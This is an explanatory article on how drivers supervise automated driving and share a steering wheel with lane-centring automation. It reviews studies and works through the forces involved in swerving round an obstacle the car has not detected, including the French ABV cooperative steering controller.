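The experiment was artificial in that the track had no other traffic and the drivers knew they were in a study. A single person also coded the videos. Simulators may distort behaviour further. In *Automation aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues studied how a spell of automated driving affects people's driving afterwards. They found smaller effects on a test track than earlier simulator studies had, but could not say whether the track's realism explained the difference.

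### Hands on the wheel

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference in the Volvo experiment, though such a rule is easier to enforce than attention. Of the drivers with the rule, 30% crashed, compared with 26% of those without it. Among the 60 drivers with classroom training, those with the rule typically started steering 1.31 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.58 seconds for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

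The sample is too small to show that the hands-on-wheel rule has no effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference in crash rates runs from 17 percentage points lower with the rule to 25 points higher. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because all 16 drivers who had only written instructions were in the group without the rule. Hands on the wheel do not guarantee a response, since nine drivers under the rule hit the obstacle.

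Moving the hands to the wheel takes little time compared with deciding to move them. High-trust drivers who started with their hands off the wheel typically touched it 1.23 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and high-trust drivers as a whole typically started steering 1.10 seconds before it. These groups overlap, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that already having their hands on the wheel would have saved the hands-off drivers about a tenth of a second.

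Holding the wheel may help drivers more when the steering goes wrong than when the car misses an obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues cite work by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road then had to hold the wheel. This made them better at handling a car that drifted out of its lane without warning. If the motor turns the wheel the wrong way, a driver holding it can feel the movement and may resist it by reflex. When the car has missed a crate, the wheel stays still and the driver feels nothing unusual. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel might also keep them from picking up a phone and looking away from the road.

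There is little evidence on this question. Pipkorn (2021) gives an overview of five studies of automated driving, four on test tracks and one on public roads. Only one compared driving with and without a rule that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. The others varied factors such as how long the automation had been on, when the car asked the driver to take over, and whether the driver was drunk.

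### Spotting the drivers who will not respond

Reminders to watch the road did not prevent the Volvo crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues report that Tivesten and colleagues analysed where the drivers looked during the 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared. Drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road ahead too little, stared too fixedly at its centre, or responded slowly to reminders. Looking at the road too little was the most common of these patterns, and 70% of the drivers who crashed showed it.

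An eye-tracking camera could in principle detect these patterns many minutes before an obstacle appears. It would be less useful in the last few seconds, when almost everyone in the experiment was looking at the road. A system that checked only whether drivers were looking ahead at that moment would have missed most of those who were about to crash.

A simulator study co-written by de Winter starts from the view that people are probably unsuited to supervising today's driving automation. It investigates a design that reverses the roles, so that the person drives and the automation steps in only if an eye tracker finds the driver distracted. The car does not announce when this backup is active, so that drivers are less tempted to rely on it. With this design, an attentive driver steers round the crate without having to work out what the car will do. A distracted driver would still depend on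 automation that may not have registered the crate.

### What a screen can show

Some cars draw the vehicles they have detected on a screen in front of the driver. This could help with the third step, since a driver who sees a lorry both on the road and on the screen knows that the car has detected it. But the screen uses the same list of objects as the automation, so if the car has missed a crate in an otherwise empty lane, the screen shows the lane as empty.

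A driver could still notice that the screen shows no symbol for the crate, but that takes time. The driver has to see the crate, look down, search the screen and look up again. If that takes 1 second, it uses half of the driver's 2-second margin. A display projected onto the windscreen would save some of this time by showing each symbol over the object it represents.

Drivers also can't be sure that a missing symbol means the car has missed an obstacle. The designers may have chosen to draw only vehicles, so a crate would not appear on the screen even if the software had registered it. A symbol that does appear can mislead too. If the Mach-E showed a stopped vehicle that its sensors had detected, a driver going faster than 65 mph could reasonably but wrongly expect the cruise control to slow for it.

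An experiment on missing indicator lights gives some idea of whether people act when a screen fails to show what it should. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) had drivers in a simulator do a word search on paper while a Level 3 car drove them along a motorway. During one overtaking manoeuvre, the turn signals failed to appear on either the central screen or the instrument panel. Of the 32 drivers with recorded simulator data, 6 took over. None took over in a comparison drive with working signals, so the missing signals probably prompted those six. The other 26 may not have noticed, or may have noticed and seen no danger, since the car went on driving normally. Drivers who had to watch the road might do better. This weak evidence offers little support for relying on drivers to notice when a screen leaves something out.

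Displays of uncertainty have the same problem. A car can warn of poor visibility or faint lane markings and show how confident it is in each object it has detected, but it has no confidence figure for an object it has not detected. A display based on the values that the Mach-E logged before the Philadelphia crash would have given the driver no reason for concern.

A more promising display would show which parts of the road the software has identified as clear. A crate might then appear as a patch of unidentified road, even if the software did not know what it was. But software that can identify such a patch could also slow the car for it, and the designer would again have to choose between needless braking and missed obstacles. Showing the patch without braking would make false alarms less disruptive, but drivers would probably learn to ignore a screen full of them.

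Information from outside the car avoids this problem because it does not depend on the car's own sensors. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* suggests that other road users or roadside equipment could warn drivers by radio that a tight bend ahead may exceed the system's limits. The same link could report a stopped car if another road user or the roadside equipment had already detected it.

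### Adding visual cues to steering torque

A display can also help the driver swerve. Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues (2019), in *Complementing Haptic Shared Control with visual feedback for obstacle avoidance*, added a display to a haptic shared control system. Drivers can feel from the torque on the wheel which way the system is steering now, but not where it plans to be in a few seconds. The display drew a line on the road showing where the car was heading, along with curves marking the sharpest turns it could make. A curve turned red if following it would take the car off the road within 0.9 seconds.

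In a simulator, 26 drivers steered at a constant 24 m/s (about 86 km/h) while obstacles 2 m wide appeared in their lane, either 1.85 or 4.7 seconds ahead. They drove without help, with the display, with the torque, and with both. The averages for the 1.85-second obstacles, and for steering on empty straight road, were:

| | Time to move clear of the obstacle | Gap when passing it | Steering reversals per second on empty straights |
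| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 1.52 s | 1.13 m | 0.49 |
| Display | 1.56 s | 0.99 m | 0.21 |
| Torque | 1.47 s | 1.35 m | 0.34 |
| Torque and display | 1.47 s | 1.26 m | 0.18 |

Adding the display to the torque made drivers pass slightly closer to the obstacle and steer more calmly on the straights. Vreugdenhil and colleagues think the display helped drivers anticipate where the car would go. The display did not make them faster. Nobody hit an obstacle in any condition, so the experiment cannot show which form of help is safest.

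The experiment also provides little evidence about obstacles that the car has missed. The torque followed a path that already led round each obstacle, as if the car had detected them all. The drivers knew that obstacles would appear, kept hold of the wheel and steered throughout, so they had no reason to wait for the car. In his master's thesis on the same experiment, *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, Vreugdenhil (2019) explains that he left obstacles off the display so that spotting them remained entirely the driver's job. Yet some drivers reported that the display drew their gaze from the far distance, where a crate 125 m away would appear, to the road just ahead.

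Vreugdenhil and colleagues propose adding a second line showing the path the automation intends to take. This could address the third step more directly than a list of detected objects, because a driver would see the line running straight through the crate instead of having to notice a missing symbol. It would work best in a car that steers around obstacles. BlueCruise only brakes, so the line would run towards the crate whether or not the car had detected it, and the display would also have to show where the car planned to slow down. Even a car that steers around obstacles might change its line too late to help the driver decide.

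## How driver and automation act on one steering wheel

In most cars, a mechanical link joins the steering wheel to the front wheels, and the automation's motor turns the same link. The car responds to the combined effect of the driver and the motor. If the motor is holding the wheel when a driver tries to swerve around an obstacle, the driver can turn the wheel the right way at the right time and still swerve too little.

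### Three torques

Torque is turning force, in newton metres (Nm). On a steering wheel with a radius of 18.5 cm, 1 Nm takes a push of 5.4 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. Three torques act on the wheel during a swerve:

*J*θ″ = τ_driver + τ_motor + τ_tyres

Here θ is the angle of the steering wheel (positive to the left), θ″ is its angular acceleration and *J* is its inertia. In the swerve worked out below, accelerating the wheel takes less than 0.1 Nm. The torques from the driver, the motor and the tyres therefore almost cancel at every moment, so the driver has to supply roughly the torque that balances the other two.

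The tyres push the steering wheel back towards straight ahead, which is why it unwinds by itself after a bend. Power steering supplies most of the torque needed to hold the wheel against them. Without power steering, the tyres would produce about 15 Nm at the steering wheel in this swerve, based on the vehicle data for a 1,500 kg car in *Shared Lateral Control with On-Line Adaptation of the Automation Degree* (Nguyen, Sentouh and colleagues, 2020).

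In its simplest form, the automation's motor acts like a spring:

τ_motor = *K*(θ_A − θ)

The stiffness *K* sets how hard the motor pulls for each radian between the actual angle θ and the automation's target angle θ_A. (One radian is about 57 degrees.) The target depends on where the car is in the lane:

θ_A = −*k* · *y*

The distance *y* runs from the lane centre to the car, again positive to the left, and *k* sets how sharply the automation steers back. Neither equation includes a term for obstacles, so if the software has not detected the crate, the automation responds to a car 3 m to the left of the lane centre as if it had drifted there.

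Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, describe this arrangement as a virtual spring that ties the wheel to a moving "home" angle. Their controller aimed at a point on the lane centre 10 m ahead of the car, as a human driver might, so the home angle also depended on the car's heading.

### A 3-metre swerve against the motor

Take the 3 m, 3-second swerve at 25 m/s again. The earlier estimate of 1.3 m/s² assumed a sideways push that switches instantly from one side to the other, which no driver can produce. If the push rises and falls smoothly, as a sine wave, it peaks at 2π*d*/*T*², or 2.1 m/s². The steering wheel angle that produces a sideways acceleration *a* is roughly

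θ = *R* · *L* · *a* / *v*²

where *L* is the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and *R* is the steering ratio, the number of degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels. The car of Nguyen and colleagues has a wheelbase of 2.47 m and a ratio of 16, which gives a peak angle of 0.132 radians, or 7.6 degrees. The formula ignores tyre slip, and a real car would need somewhat more.

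The driver turns the wheel 7.6 degrees to the left, back through the centre, 7.6 degrees to the right and back to straight ahead, which is a small movement at motorway speed. For lane centring, this example uses illustrative values of *K* = 20 Nm/rad and *k* = 0.1 rad/m. It also assumes that power steering leaves the driver 2.5 Nm of tyre torque to hold at 7.6 degrees, close to the 2.47 Nm that a simulated driver needed to overtake by hand in *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (Mbanisi, Kimpara and colleagues, 2022).

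| Time into the swerve | Distance from lane centre | Wheel angle | Automation's target angle | Motor torque | Driver's torque | Driver's torque without lane centring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 s | 0.3 m | 7.6° left | 1.6° right | 3.2 Nm right | 5.7 Nm left | 2.5 Nm left |
| 1.5 s | 1.5 m | 0° | 8.6° right | 3.0 Nm right | 3.0 Nm left | 0 |
| 2.25 s | 2.7 m | 7.6° right | 15.6° right | 2.8 Nm right | 0.3 Nm left | 2.5 Nm right |
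| 3 s | 3.0 m | 0° | 17.2° right | 6.0 Nm right | 6.0 Nm left | 0 |

The motor pulls to the right with about 3 Nm for most of the swerve. Once the car is passing the crate, parallel to its lane and 3 m off centre, the pull doubles to 6 Nm and stays there.

The driver's effort also changes sharply. It starts high, falls almost to zero at 2.25 seconds, when the motor happens to be turning the wheel the way the driver wants, and then climbs to 6 Nm within 0.75 seconds. A driver who relaxes when little effort is needed has to tense up again just as the car draws level with the crate. If the driver let go there, the motor would turn the wheel about 9 degrees to the right against the tyres, and in about a second the car would be 1 m closer to its old path.

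A controller that aims 10 m ahead, like Griffiths and Gillespie's, would pull harder in the middle of the swerve, because the car is then pointing about 4.6 degrees away from the lane. That angle puts the aim point another 0.8 m off target and adds 1.6 Nm of torque.

### Torque that builds up

A motor that acts only as a spring needs an error to produce any torque, so in a steady crosswind the car settles slightly to one side of the lane's centre. Engineers often fix this with an integral term, which adds up the error over time and increases the torque until the error disappears.

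The error does not disappear while a driver steers round an obstacle. Suppose the integral term adds 40 Nm for every radian of error that lasts a second, so that an error of 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees) held for 1 second adds 6 Nm. In the swerve above, the error starts small and reaches 0.3 radians, and by the end of the 3 seconds the integral term would have added 18 Nm to the spring's 6 Nm. The driver would be holding 24 Nm, or 130 newtons at the rim, and the load would grow by 12 Nm for every second spent beside the crate.

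When the driver steers back, the integral term still applies its stored torque to the right, which carries the car past the centre of its lane unless the software resets or limits the term.

Shoji, Nakade and colleagues (2023), engineers at the steering supplier JTEKT, write in *Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving* that precise angle control treats the driver's input as a disturbance and rejects it. The better a system holds its lane against wind and ruts, the more it also resists the driver, unless its designers add a way to distinguish the driver's input from those disturbances.

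### What comes through the wheel

The motor's pull also informs the driver, which is the purpose of haptic shared control. In the spring equation, the driver's hands feel a pull equal to *K* times the gap between the two angles. The direction of the pull shows which way the automation is steering, and its size shows how large the gap is.

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, call the stiffness of this connection the level of haptic authority. With no stiffness, the driver steers alone. If the connection is too stiff for anyone to overpower, the car is in effect fully automatic. A designer can choose any level in between. Griffiths and Gillespie explain that a stiff spring makes the automation hard to overpower, while a weak one lets disturbances push the car about when the driver is not helping. They chose a very weak spring, 1.2 Nm/rad, and capped the motor's torque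 at 0.82 Nm. With that stiffness, the pull beside the crate in the example would be about 0.4 Nm instead of 6 Nm.

A driver and automation sharing a steering wheel have been compared to two people gripping the same wheel, each of whom feels what the other intends and how strongly. The comparison fails when the automation misses an obstacle. A human co-driver who was unsure of the road ahead would probably loosen their grip, but a motor with a fixed stiffness pulls just as firmly when the software has missed a crate as when the lane is clear.

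The pull also comes late, because the driver feels it only after starting to turn. Even then, the driver can't tell from the resistance whether the car has detected the crate, since a car that had detected it and was going to swerve half a second later would resist in the same way. Drivers who take the resistance as a sign that the car has better information may ease off when they should push harder.

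### Tense arms

A driver's arms also act like a spring, holding the wheel near an intended angle. The harder opposing muscles work against each other, the more firmly the arms hold it. Engineers call this resistance impedance, which includes stiffness (resistance to displacement), damping (resistance to speed) and inertia.

Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi (2020), in *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm*, give an equation for the wheel angle that results when two such springs hold the same wheel. Leaving out damping, inertia and the tyres, it reduces to a weighted average:

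θ = (*K*_H θ_H + *K* θ_A) / (*K*_H + *K*)

The driver tries to hold the steering wheel at an intended angle θ_H with stiffness *K*_H, while the automation has its own intended angle and stiffness. The wheel settles closer to the stiffer one's intended angle, so drivers can raise their authority by tensing their arms.

Tanaka, Yamada and colleagues, in *Vehicle Active Steering Control System Based on Human Mechanical Impedance Properties*, measured how stiffly people can hold a steering wheel. Six male students held a wheel while a motor jolted it briefly, and the researchers calculated the stiffness from the wheel's response. With the wheel straight, the stiffness was roughly 10 Nm/rad when the students were relaxed and 27 Nm/rad when they were holding a torque of 6 Nm.

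Suppose the driver intends to steer 8 degrees left, the automation's target is 8 degrees right, and *K* is 20 Nm/rad. If the driver's arms are relaxed, the wheel settles 2.7 degrees to the right, towards the crate. If they are tense, it settles 1.2 degrees to the left, which is still far too little. To get the full 8 degrees, the tense driver has to push as if aiming for about 20 degrees. In simulations by Izadi and colleagues where the automation's stiffness was fixed, the two commands cancelled and the wheel stayed near zero, so the car would have driven straight on.

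In the simulations in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, a driver steering alone came closer to the intended angle as tensing increased arm stiffness and damping.

Researchers disagree about whether damping in a driver's arms rises or falls as the driver pushes harder on the wheel. According to the review *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020), Pick and Cole found that opposing a steady torque and tensing the arms both increase the arms' stiffness and damping. Tanaka and colleagues found that stiffness rose with torque but damping fell. They suggest that their result differs from earlier ones because they measured around the axis of the steering wheel. If damping does fall, a driver pushing hard in an emergency has stiff arms that are prone to overshoot.

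Tense arms are also an imperfect sign that the driver disagrees with the car. *Influence of steering wheel stiffness and road width on drivers’ neuromuscular stiffness* notes that drivers stiffen their arms on narrow roads and adjust that stiffness to the feel of the wheel.

### The cost of conflict

The first effect of a conflict between driver and automation is delay. If the driver applies the torques that work without lane centring, 2.5 Nm to the left and then 2.5 Nm to the right, the wheel turns only about half as far because the motor opposes them. The car never gets more than 0.9 m from the lane centre and is only 0.3 m from it after 3 seconds, so it hits the crate. Real drivers do better because they push harder when the car does not respond, but they have to notice first, and in the example they have no time to spare.

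Conflict also takes effort. Mbanisi and colleagues simulated a driver's arms and body during an overtaking manoeuvre, with a motor that pulled at 72.7 Nm/rad up to a cap of 5 Nm. A motor that stiff reaches its cap when the two angles are only 4 degrees apart. They calculated how far the torque at the right shoulder departed from its normal level, added up over 20 seconds:

| Extra load on the right shoulder (Nm·s) | Tense arms | Relaxed arms |
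| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver steers alone | 27 | 18 |
| Automation agrees with the driver | 15 | 4 |
| Both overtake, but on different paths | 45 | 20 |
| Driver overtakes, automation stays in lane | 119 | 88 |

When the driver and the automation agreed, the motor reduced the driver's peak steering torque from 2.47 Nm to 1.04 Nm. When they disagreed about whether to overtake at all, the force on the driver's right hand reached 30 N and the car strayed up to 0.64 m from the intended path, compared with 0.25 m when they agreed. Mbanisi and colleagues were considering a case where the automation stays in lane because there is a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. The automation is right in that case, but the torques on the wheel are the same as when it has failed to detect an obstacle such as a crate.

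The figures come from a computer model with fixed arm stiffness, and no human driver took part. They are better evidence of the relative size of the loads than of what a driver would feel.

An adult can produce any of these forces. Abbink and colleagues argue that drivers always remain in control if the motor cannot exceed the driver's maximum force. By that standard, the 6 Nm in the example is harmless, since the driver needs only 32 newtons at the rim to counter it. But the driver has 3 seconds for this swerve and has to place the car to within a few tens of centimetres, so a force much too weak to make the manoeuvre impossible can still spoil it.

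### When the motor lets go

The driver's push becomes a hazard if the motor stops suddenly. Beside the crate, the driver is holding the wheel straight against 6 Nm from the motor. With an arm stiffness of 27 Nm/rad, the driver has to push as if aiming to turn the wheel 13 degrees to the left. If the motor cuts out, only the tyres oppose that push, and the wheel swings towards a new balance about 7.5 degrees to the left. With the stiffness and inertia that Tanaka and colleagues measured, it gets there in about a tenth of a second and then overshoots, before the driver can react.

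An angle of 7.5 degrees is as large as the one needed for the whole swerve. If the driver takes half a second to correct it, the car is a quarter of a metre further left and moving sideways towards the next lane at 1 m/s. These figures are calculated from measured arm properties, and a driver who expects the release would do better.

Many cars let go on purpose. Shoji and colleagues write that lane centring typically switches off when the driver opposes it with more than a certain torque, and that designers keep this threshold low in systems that steer gently. In the worked example, the threshold decides when the release happens and how violent it is:

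| Driver's torque that switches the motor off | When it switches off | Motor torque that disappears | Jump of the wheel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 Nm | 0.3 s | 1.6 Nm | about 3° |
| 5 Nm | 0.6 s | 2.7 Nm | about 4° |
| 5.9 Nm | 3.0 s | 6 Nm | about 7.5° |

The 5.9 Nm threshold is the worst of these. The driver's torque peaks at 5.8 Nm early in the swerve, so the motor stays on until the torque passes 5.9 Nm, as the car draws level with the crate. The numbers would differ for another car, but a high threshold will generally make the release later and harder. The 3 Nm threshold works well here, except that any low threshold causes accidental switch-offs.

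Shoji and colleagues prefer to fade out the motor's share gradually, which avoids the jump and gives the driver's arms time to adjust, but leaves some resistance during the fade. Fading over 1 second from the 3 Nm threshold would leave the driver pushing against a weakening motor for the first third of the swerve. In *Driver Steering Override for Lane-Keeping Aid Using Computer-Aided Engineering*, Katzourakis, Lazic and colleagues adjusted the strength of a lane-keeping system according to the driver's steering torque and road information. They tested several such strategies in a real car and concluded that the choice of strategy affects how much the system helps.

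### Capping the torque

Designers can also leave the motor on and limit how hard it pulls. With a 3 Nm cap, the driver in the example would have to hold 3 Nm beside the crate instead of 6, and an integral term could not raise the torque any further. The rules for production cars also limit how much force a driver may have to apply.

A torque cap weakens the system in ordinary driving. With the tyre torque assumed above, a 3 Nm motor could still hold the car in a bend of 250 m radius at 25 m/s, while a 1 Nm motor could do so only in bends of about 750 m radius or more. Wind and uneven roads would leave both motors with less torque for cornering.

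Another approach is to soften the wheel only in the direction of danger. Abbink and colleagues describe experiments by Della Penna and others in which the motor reduced the wheel's stiffness around the angle that led into an obstacle, so that the wheel moved easily to either side. In a simulator, drivers crashed less often, used less force and responded at least a tenth of a second sooner with the system than without it. The method works only if the car detects the obstacle, so it cannot help when the software has missed one.

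Shoji and colleagues propose software that converts the driver's torque into an angle and adds it to the automation's target. The motor follows the sum, so it no longer counteracts the driver's input. A software spring gives the driver a light pull towards the automation's path. They tried it in a car on a winding road, where the driver steered away from roadworks for about 6 seconds while the automation stayed on. When the driver lets go, the car returns to its planned path, so a driver avoiding a crate would have to keep hold of the wheel until the car was well past it. Shoji and colleagues leave the question of when a return is safe to the software that plans the route and manoeuvres.

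### Steering by wire

In a steer-by-wire car, no shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. A sensor reads the angle of the steering wheel, software sets how far the front wheels should turn, and a motor turns them. A second motor at the steering wheel produces whatever feel the designers choose, including none. Because the two motors are separate, the driver no longer has to overpower the one that turns the front wheels.

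When driver and automation disagree, the software has to combine their two steering angles. If it simply adds them, a driver 3 m from the lane centre has to hold the wheel 17 degrees to the left to cancel the automation's 17 degrees to the right and keep the car straight. If the automation then switches off, the driver's full 17 degrees takes effect and the car swerves at 4.7 m/s², over twice the peak of the original manoeuvre. Abbink and colleagues also object to mixing inputs in this way because, they argue, people find it hard to understand when and how to disagree with automation if they cannot tell its contribution from their own. The machine also responds differently from one moment to the next, which probably weakens the driver's or pilot's sense of how it handles.

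Steer-by-wire also allows the steering wheel to stay still while the car steers itself. Shoji and colleagues consider this more comfortable, but the steering wheel's angle may not match that of the front wheels when the driver grabs it. The system must then align the two quickly enough not to hold the driver back, but slowly enough that the steering wheel does not jerk in the driver's hands. Shoji and colleagues suggest starting the alignment as soon as a sensor detects hands on the steering wheel, and letting the driver steer throughout.

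## A steering controller designed for undetected obstacles

For cars with an ordinary steering column, Soualmi and colleagues tried to make the motor cooperate with a driver who steers round an obstacle that the E-copilot has not detected. The E-copilot measures the driver's torque and adjusts its own, and it is meant to stay on throughout. The design does not help the car detect the obstacle.

### A project for traffic jams

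The controller was developed in ABV (*Automatisation Basse Vitesse*, "low-speed automation"), a French research project. The project ran for 42 months and cost about €5.5 million, of which the French National Research Agency (ANR) paid €2.2 million. Soualmi's doctoral thesis, *Human-Machine Cooperation for an Automated Driving*, was part of the project.

ABV cars would drive themselves below 50 km/h on motorways and urban expressways prone to jams. According to the project's final report, ANR's *Compte-rendu de fin de projet* (2015), they would do so only on "secured" routes, which have good markings and support for mapping and locating the car. These features help a car follow the road, but do little to help it deal with a new obstacle, such as a crate that has just fallen off a lorry.

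The ABV project aimed for levels of automation at which the driver no longer has to supervise. Its final report, however, concludes that a human must keep supervising because only a human can react to situations the electronic copilot has not foreseen, so in practice ABV needed a Level 2 driver.

The low speed also changes which manoeuvre works best. At 90 km/h, a driver can leave steering round a stationary crate slightly later than braking for it. At 50 km/h the reverse is true:

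| Time left when the driver acts | Sideways acceleration to move 3 m | Deceleration to stop from 50 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 3.0 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 5.3 m/s² | 4.6 m/s² |
| 1 s | 12 m/s² | 6.9 m/s² |

At 50 km/h on dry asphalt, a driver 1 second away from an obstacle can still stop but can no longer steer around it. Steering is the better choice mainly for drivers who act early or have another vehicle close behind. The case for a cooperative steering controller is therefore stronger at motorway speed than at the speeds ABV was meant for.

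### What switches the automation off

Sentouh and colleagues describe four modes. In one of them, an emergency stop, the car brings itself to a halt. The other three divide the driving as follows:

| Mode | Steering | Speed | Driver actions that end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Driver | Driver | None needed |
| ASIC | Driver | Car | Pressing the manual button, braking, or pushing the accelerator past its hard point |
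| SCOUT | Car, but the driver can join in | Car | The same, or turning the wheel too hard or too fast |

The E-copilot steers in SCOUT, so this is the mode in which a driver would have to avoid an undetected obstacle. Braking ends SCOUT, so a driver who brakes for the crate before swerving steers alone, which is probably the simplest way to avoid the conflict.

A driver who only steers stays in SCOUT up to the torque and steering-wheel speed limits. Sentouh and colleagues give no figure for either, and they set the speed limit for the steering wheel by experiment. The steering formula from the previous section shows roughly where that limit would have to be. At 50 km/h, the 3 m swerve in 3 seconds needs a peak steering-wheel angle of about 25 degrees and a peak turning speed of 51 degrees per second. At 90 km/h, the same swerve needs 7.6 degrees and 16 degrees per second.

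A driver who reacts late must turn the steering wheel much faster. At 50 km/h, completing the swerve in 2 seconds instead of 3 takes about 170 degrees per second. A threshold of 100 degrees per second would keep the E-copilot on for the early driver but switch it off for the late one, who would have to steer alone in the harder manoeuvre.

SCOUT also uses a monitoring system made by Continental to check that the driver is watching the road. If SCOUT finds a fault in its own steering function, it switches to a simpler mode if the driver is alert and attentive, and otherwise starts an emergency stop. These checks don't help when the car fails to detect a crate, because the software has found no fault and nearly all the Volvo drivers who crashed were watching the road.

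### Cooperating at the wheel and over the path

Sentouh and colleagues separate two levels of cooperation. At the lower level, the driver and the motor both act on the wheel, and the controller is meant to limit the conflict between them. At the higher level, the driver and the automation cooperate on which path the car should follow.

The higher level would deal with the crate more thoroughly, because the conflict lasts only as long as the automation's path runs through the crate. ABV's planning software calculated up to four paths at a time: staying in lane, moving left, moving right, and stopping on the emergency lane. Drivers could request a lane change through the car's interface, and the software offered it only if it classed the change as safe. But a driver with 2 seconds to react has no time to look for a button on a touch screen.

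The published tests cover only the steering wheel. Sentouh and colleagues assume that the planner has a single valid path, so when the driver pulls out round an obstacle, the E-copilot still steers toward the lane the driver has just left. The group's *Cooperative Steering Assist Control System* (Sentouh, Soualmi and colleagues, 2013) proposed a decision algorithm that shifts authority between the driver and the automation during lane changes. The later *Cooperative Trajectory Planning for Haptic Shared Control Between Driver and Automation* gives drivers more freedom to swerve within a predefined lane. That would help with a pothole, but not with an obstacle that requires a 3 m swerve, which would take the car out of the lane.

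### A model of the car

To design a controller, engineers need equations for how the car responds to torque on the wheel. Nguyen and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2014 paper, set out the model they carried over from their earlier work on lane keeping and obstacle avoidance. It treats the car as a bicycle, with one front and one rear wheel, and describes its state at any moment with six numbers:

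| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| *v*_y | How fast the car is moving sideways |
| *r* | How fast it is turning |
| ψ | The angle between the car and the lane |
| *y* | The distance from the lane centre, measured at a point 5 m ahead |
| δ | The angle of the front wheels |
| δ′ | How fast that angle is changing |

If *x* stands for all six together, the model is

*x*′ = *Ax* + *B*(τ_driver + τ_motor) + wind

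The matrix *A* describes how each number affects the others, and *B* describes the effect of torque. Torque appears only in the equation for δ′, so it first changes how fast the front wheels turn, then their angle, then how the car turns and slides sideways, and finally its heading and position in the lane. A swerve therefore takes time even when the torque is large.

### A model of the driver

A plain lane-keeping controller has no equation for the driver. Soualmi and colleagues added one. In the version given by Nguyen and colleagues, the driver's torque depends on two visual angles:

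τ_driver = *K*₁θ_near + *K*₂θ_far

The near angle shows how far the car is off its line a short way ahead:

θ_near = *y*/(0.8*v*) + ψ

Here 0.8 seconds is how far ahead the driver looks, and *v* is the car's speed. The far angle is the angle between the car's heading and the tangent point, where the driver's line of sight touches the inside edge of the bend. The model estimates this angle from how the car is turning, with a look-ahead time of half a second. The gains *K*₁ and *K*₂ represent the driver's style, and the researchers fit them to recorded driving.

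This model describes a driver who wants to stay in the lane. If the car passes the crate at 25 m/s, 3 m to the left of the lane centre and parallel to it, the near angle is 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees). The model then predicts that the driver will steer right, back towards the crate's lane, but the real driver is holding the wheel to stop the car from moving that way.

So the prediction is wrong in the case the controller was designed for. The design can still help because the controller uses the torque the driver actually applies. ANR explains that the driver's torque is added as a state so that the design criterion can include the conflict between the driver and the controller. The model supplies the missing equation, so the designer can calculate how a driver and a motor on the same wheel affect each other.

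### Putting a price on conflict

The criterion is linear quadratic, a standard type. The designer lists the quantities that should stay small, such as the distance from the lane centre and the motor's torque, squares each one, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results over time. An algorithm then finds the controller that minimises the total. That controller is a list of gains, one for each state, and the motor's torque is the sum of the states multiplied by their gains. A heavier weight on lane position makes the controller stiffer, and a weight on conflict makes it yield more.

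A much simplified example shows how this works. Let τ_lane be the torque that plain lane centring would apply, and choose τ_motor to minimise

(τ_motor − τ_lane)² − 2*s* · τ_motor · τ_driver

The first term penalises departures from lane keeping. The second adds a cost when the two torques oppose each other and subtracts one when they agree, and *s* sets how much this matters. The minimum is at

τ_motor = τ_lane + *s* · τ_driver

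The motor keeps the lane as before but adds a share of whatever the driver is doing. Beside the crate, that reduces the 6 Nm that the driver had to hold in the earlier example:

| *s* | Driver's torque to keep the car straight beside the crate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 Nm |
| 0.5 | 4 Nm |
| 1 | 3 Nm |
| 2 | 2 Nm |

If the driver lets go, τ_driver drops to zero and the motor immediately returns to its full 6 Nm, pulling towards the crate's lane. The values of *s* are invented, and the real criterion works over several seconds, not at a single instant. But any controller of this kind yields only while the driver keeps pushing.

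### One controller for many speeds

The matrix *A* changes with the car's speed. Ignoring tyre slip, a given wheel angle produces nearly eight times as much sideways acceleration at 25 m/s as at 9 m/s, so gains that suit one speed would make the steering sluggish or twitchy at the other.

The Takagi-Sugeno method, named after two Japanese engineers, deals with this by blending. The designer takes the extreme values of whatever changes in the model, works out a simple linear controller for each combination of extremes, and mixes these controllers according to the current speed. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, speed appears both as *v* and as 1/*v*, and the method treats these as if they could vary separately. That makes four controllers for speed alone. With a range of 9 to 25 m/s, a car at 50 km/h would use them in these proportions:

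| | 1/*v* at its 9 m/s value | 1/*v* at its 25 m/s value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ***v* at 9 m/s** | 31% | 38% |
| ***v* at 25 m/s** | 14% | 17% |

Two of the four models assume speeds of 9 and 25 m/s at the same time, which is impossible for a real car. They are included because the four together reproduce the original equations exactly at every speed in between. The designer must also check that the blend is stable, because mixing stable controllers can produce an unstable one. Nguyen and colleagues do this by finding a single energy-like quantity that keeps decreasing for any mixture.

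Nguyen and colleagues' stability proof holds only while the front axle stays within 1.75 m of the lane centre and the driver steers as the driver model predicts. A driver going round a crate breaks both conditions, so the car may remain stable, but the proof no longer guarantees it. They also note that during obstacle avoidance the torque their controller computes tends to reach its limit, as the controller acts to compensate for the driver's torque.

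### Three obstacles in a simulator

The team first tested the controller in a computer simulation. In the run reported by ANR, a simulated driver shared lane keeping with the E-copilot, steered around an obstacle that the controller had no information about, and then let go. The car moved about 3 m off its path, and ANR describes the conflict during the manoeuvre as low. This was an easy test for the cooperative controller, at least during lane keeping, when the simulated driver was a driver model.

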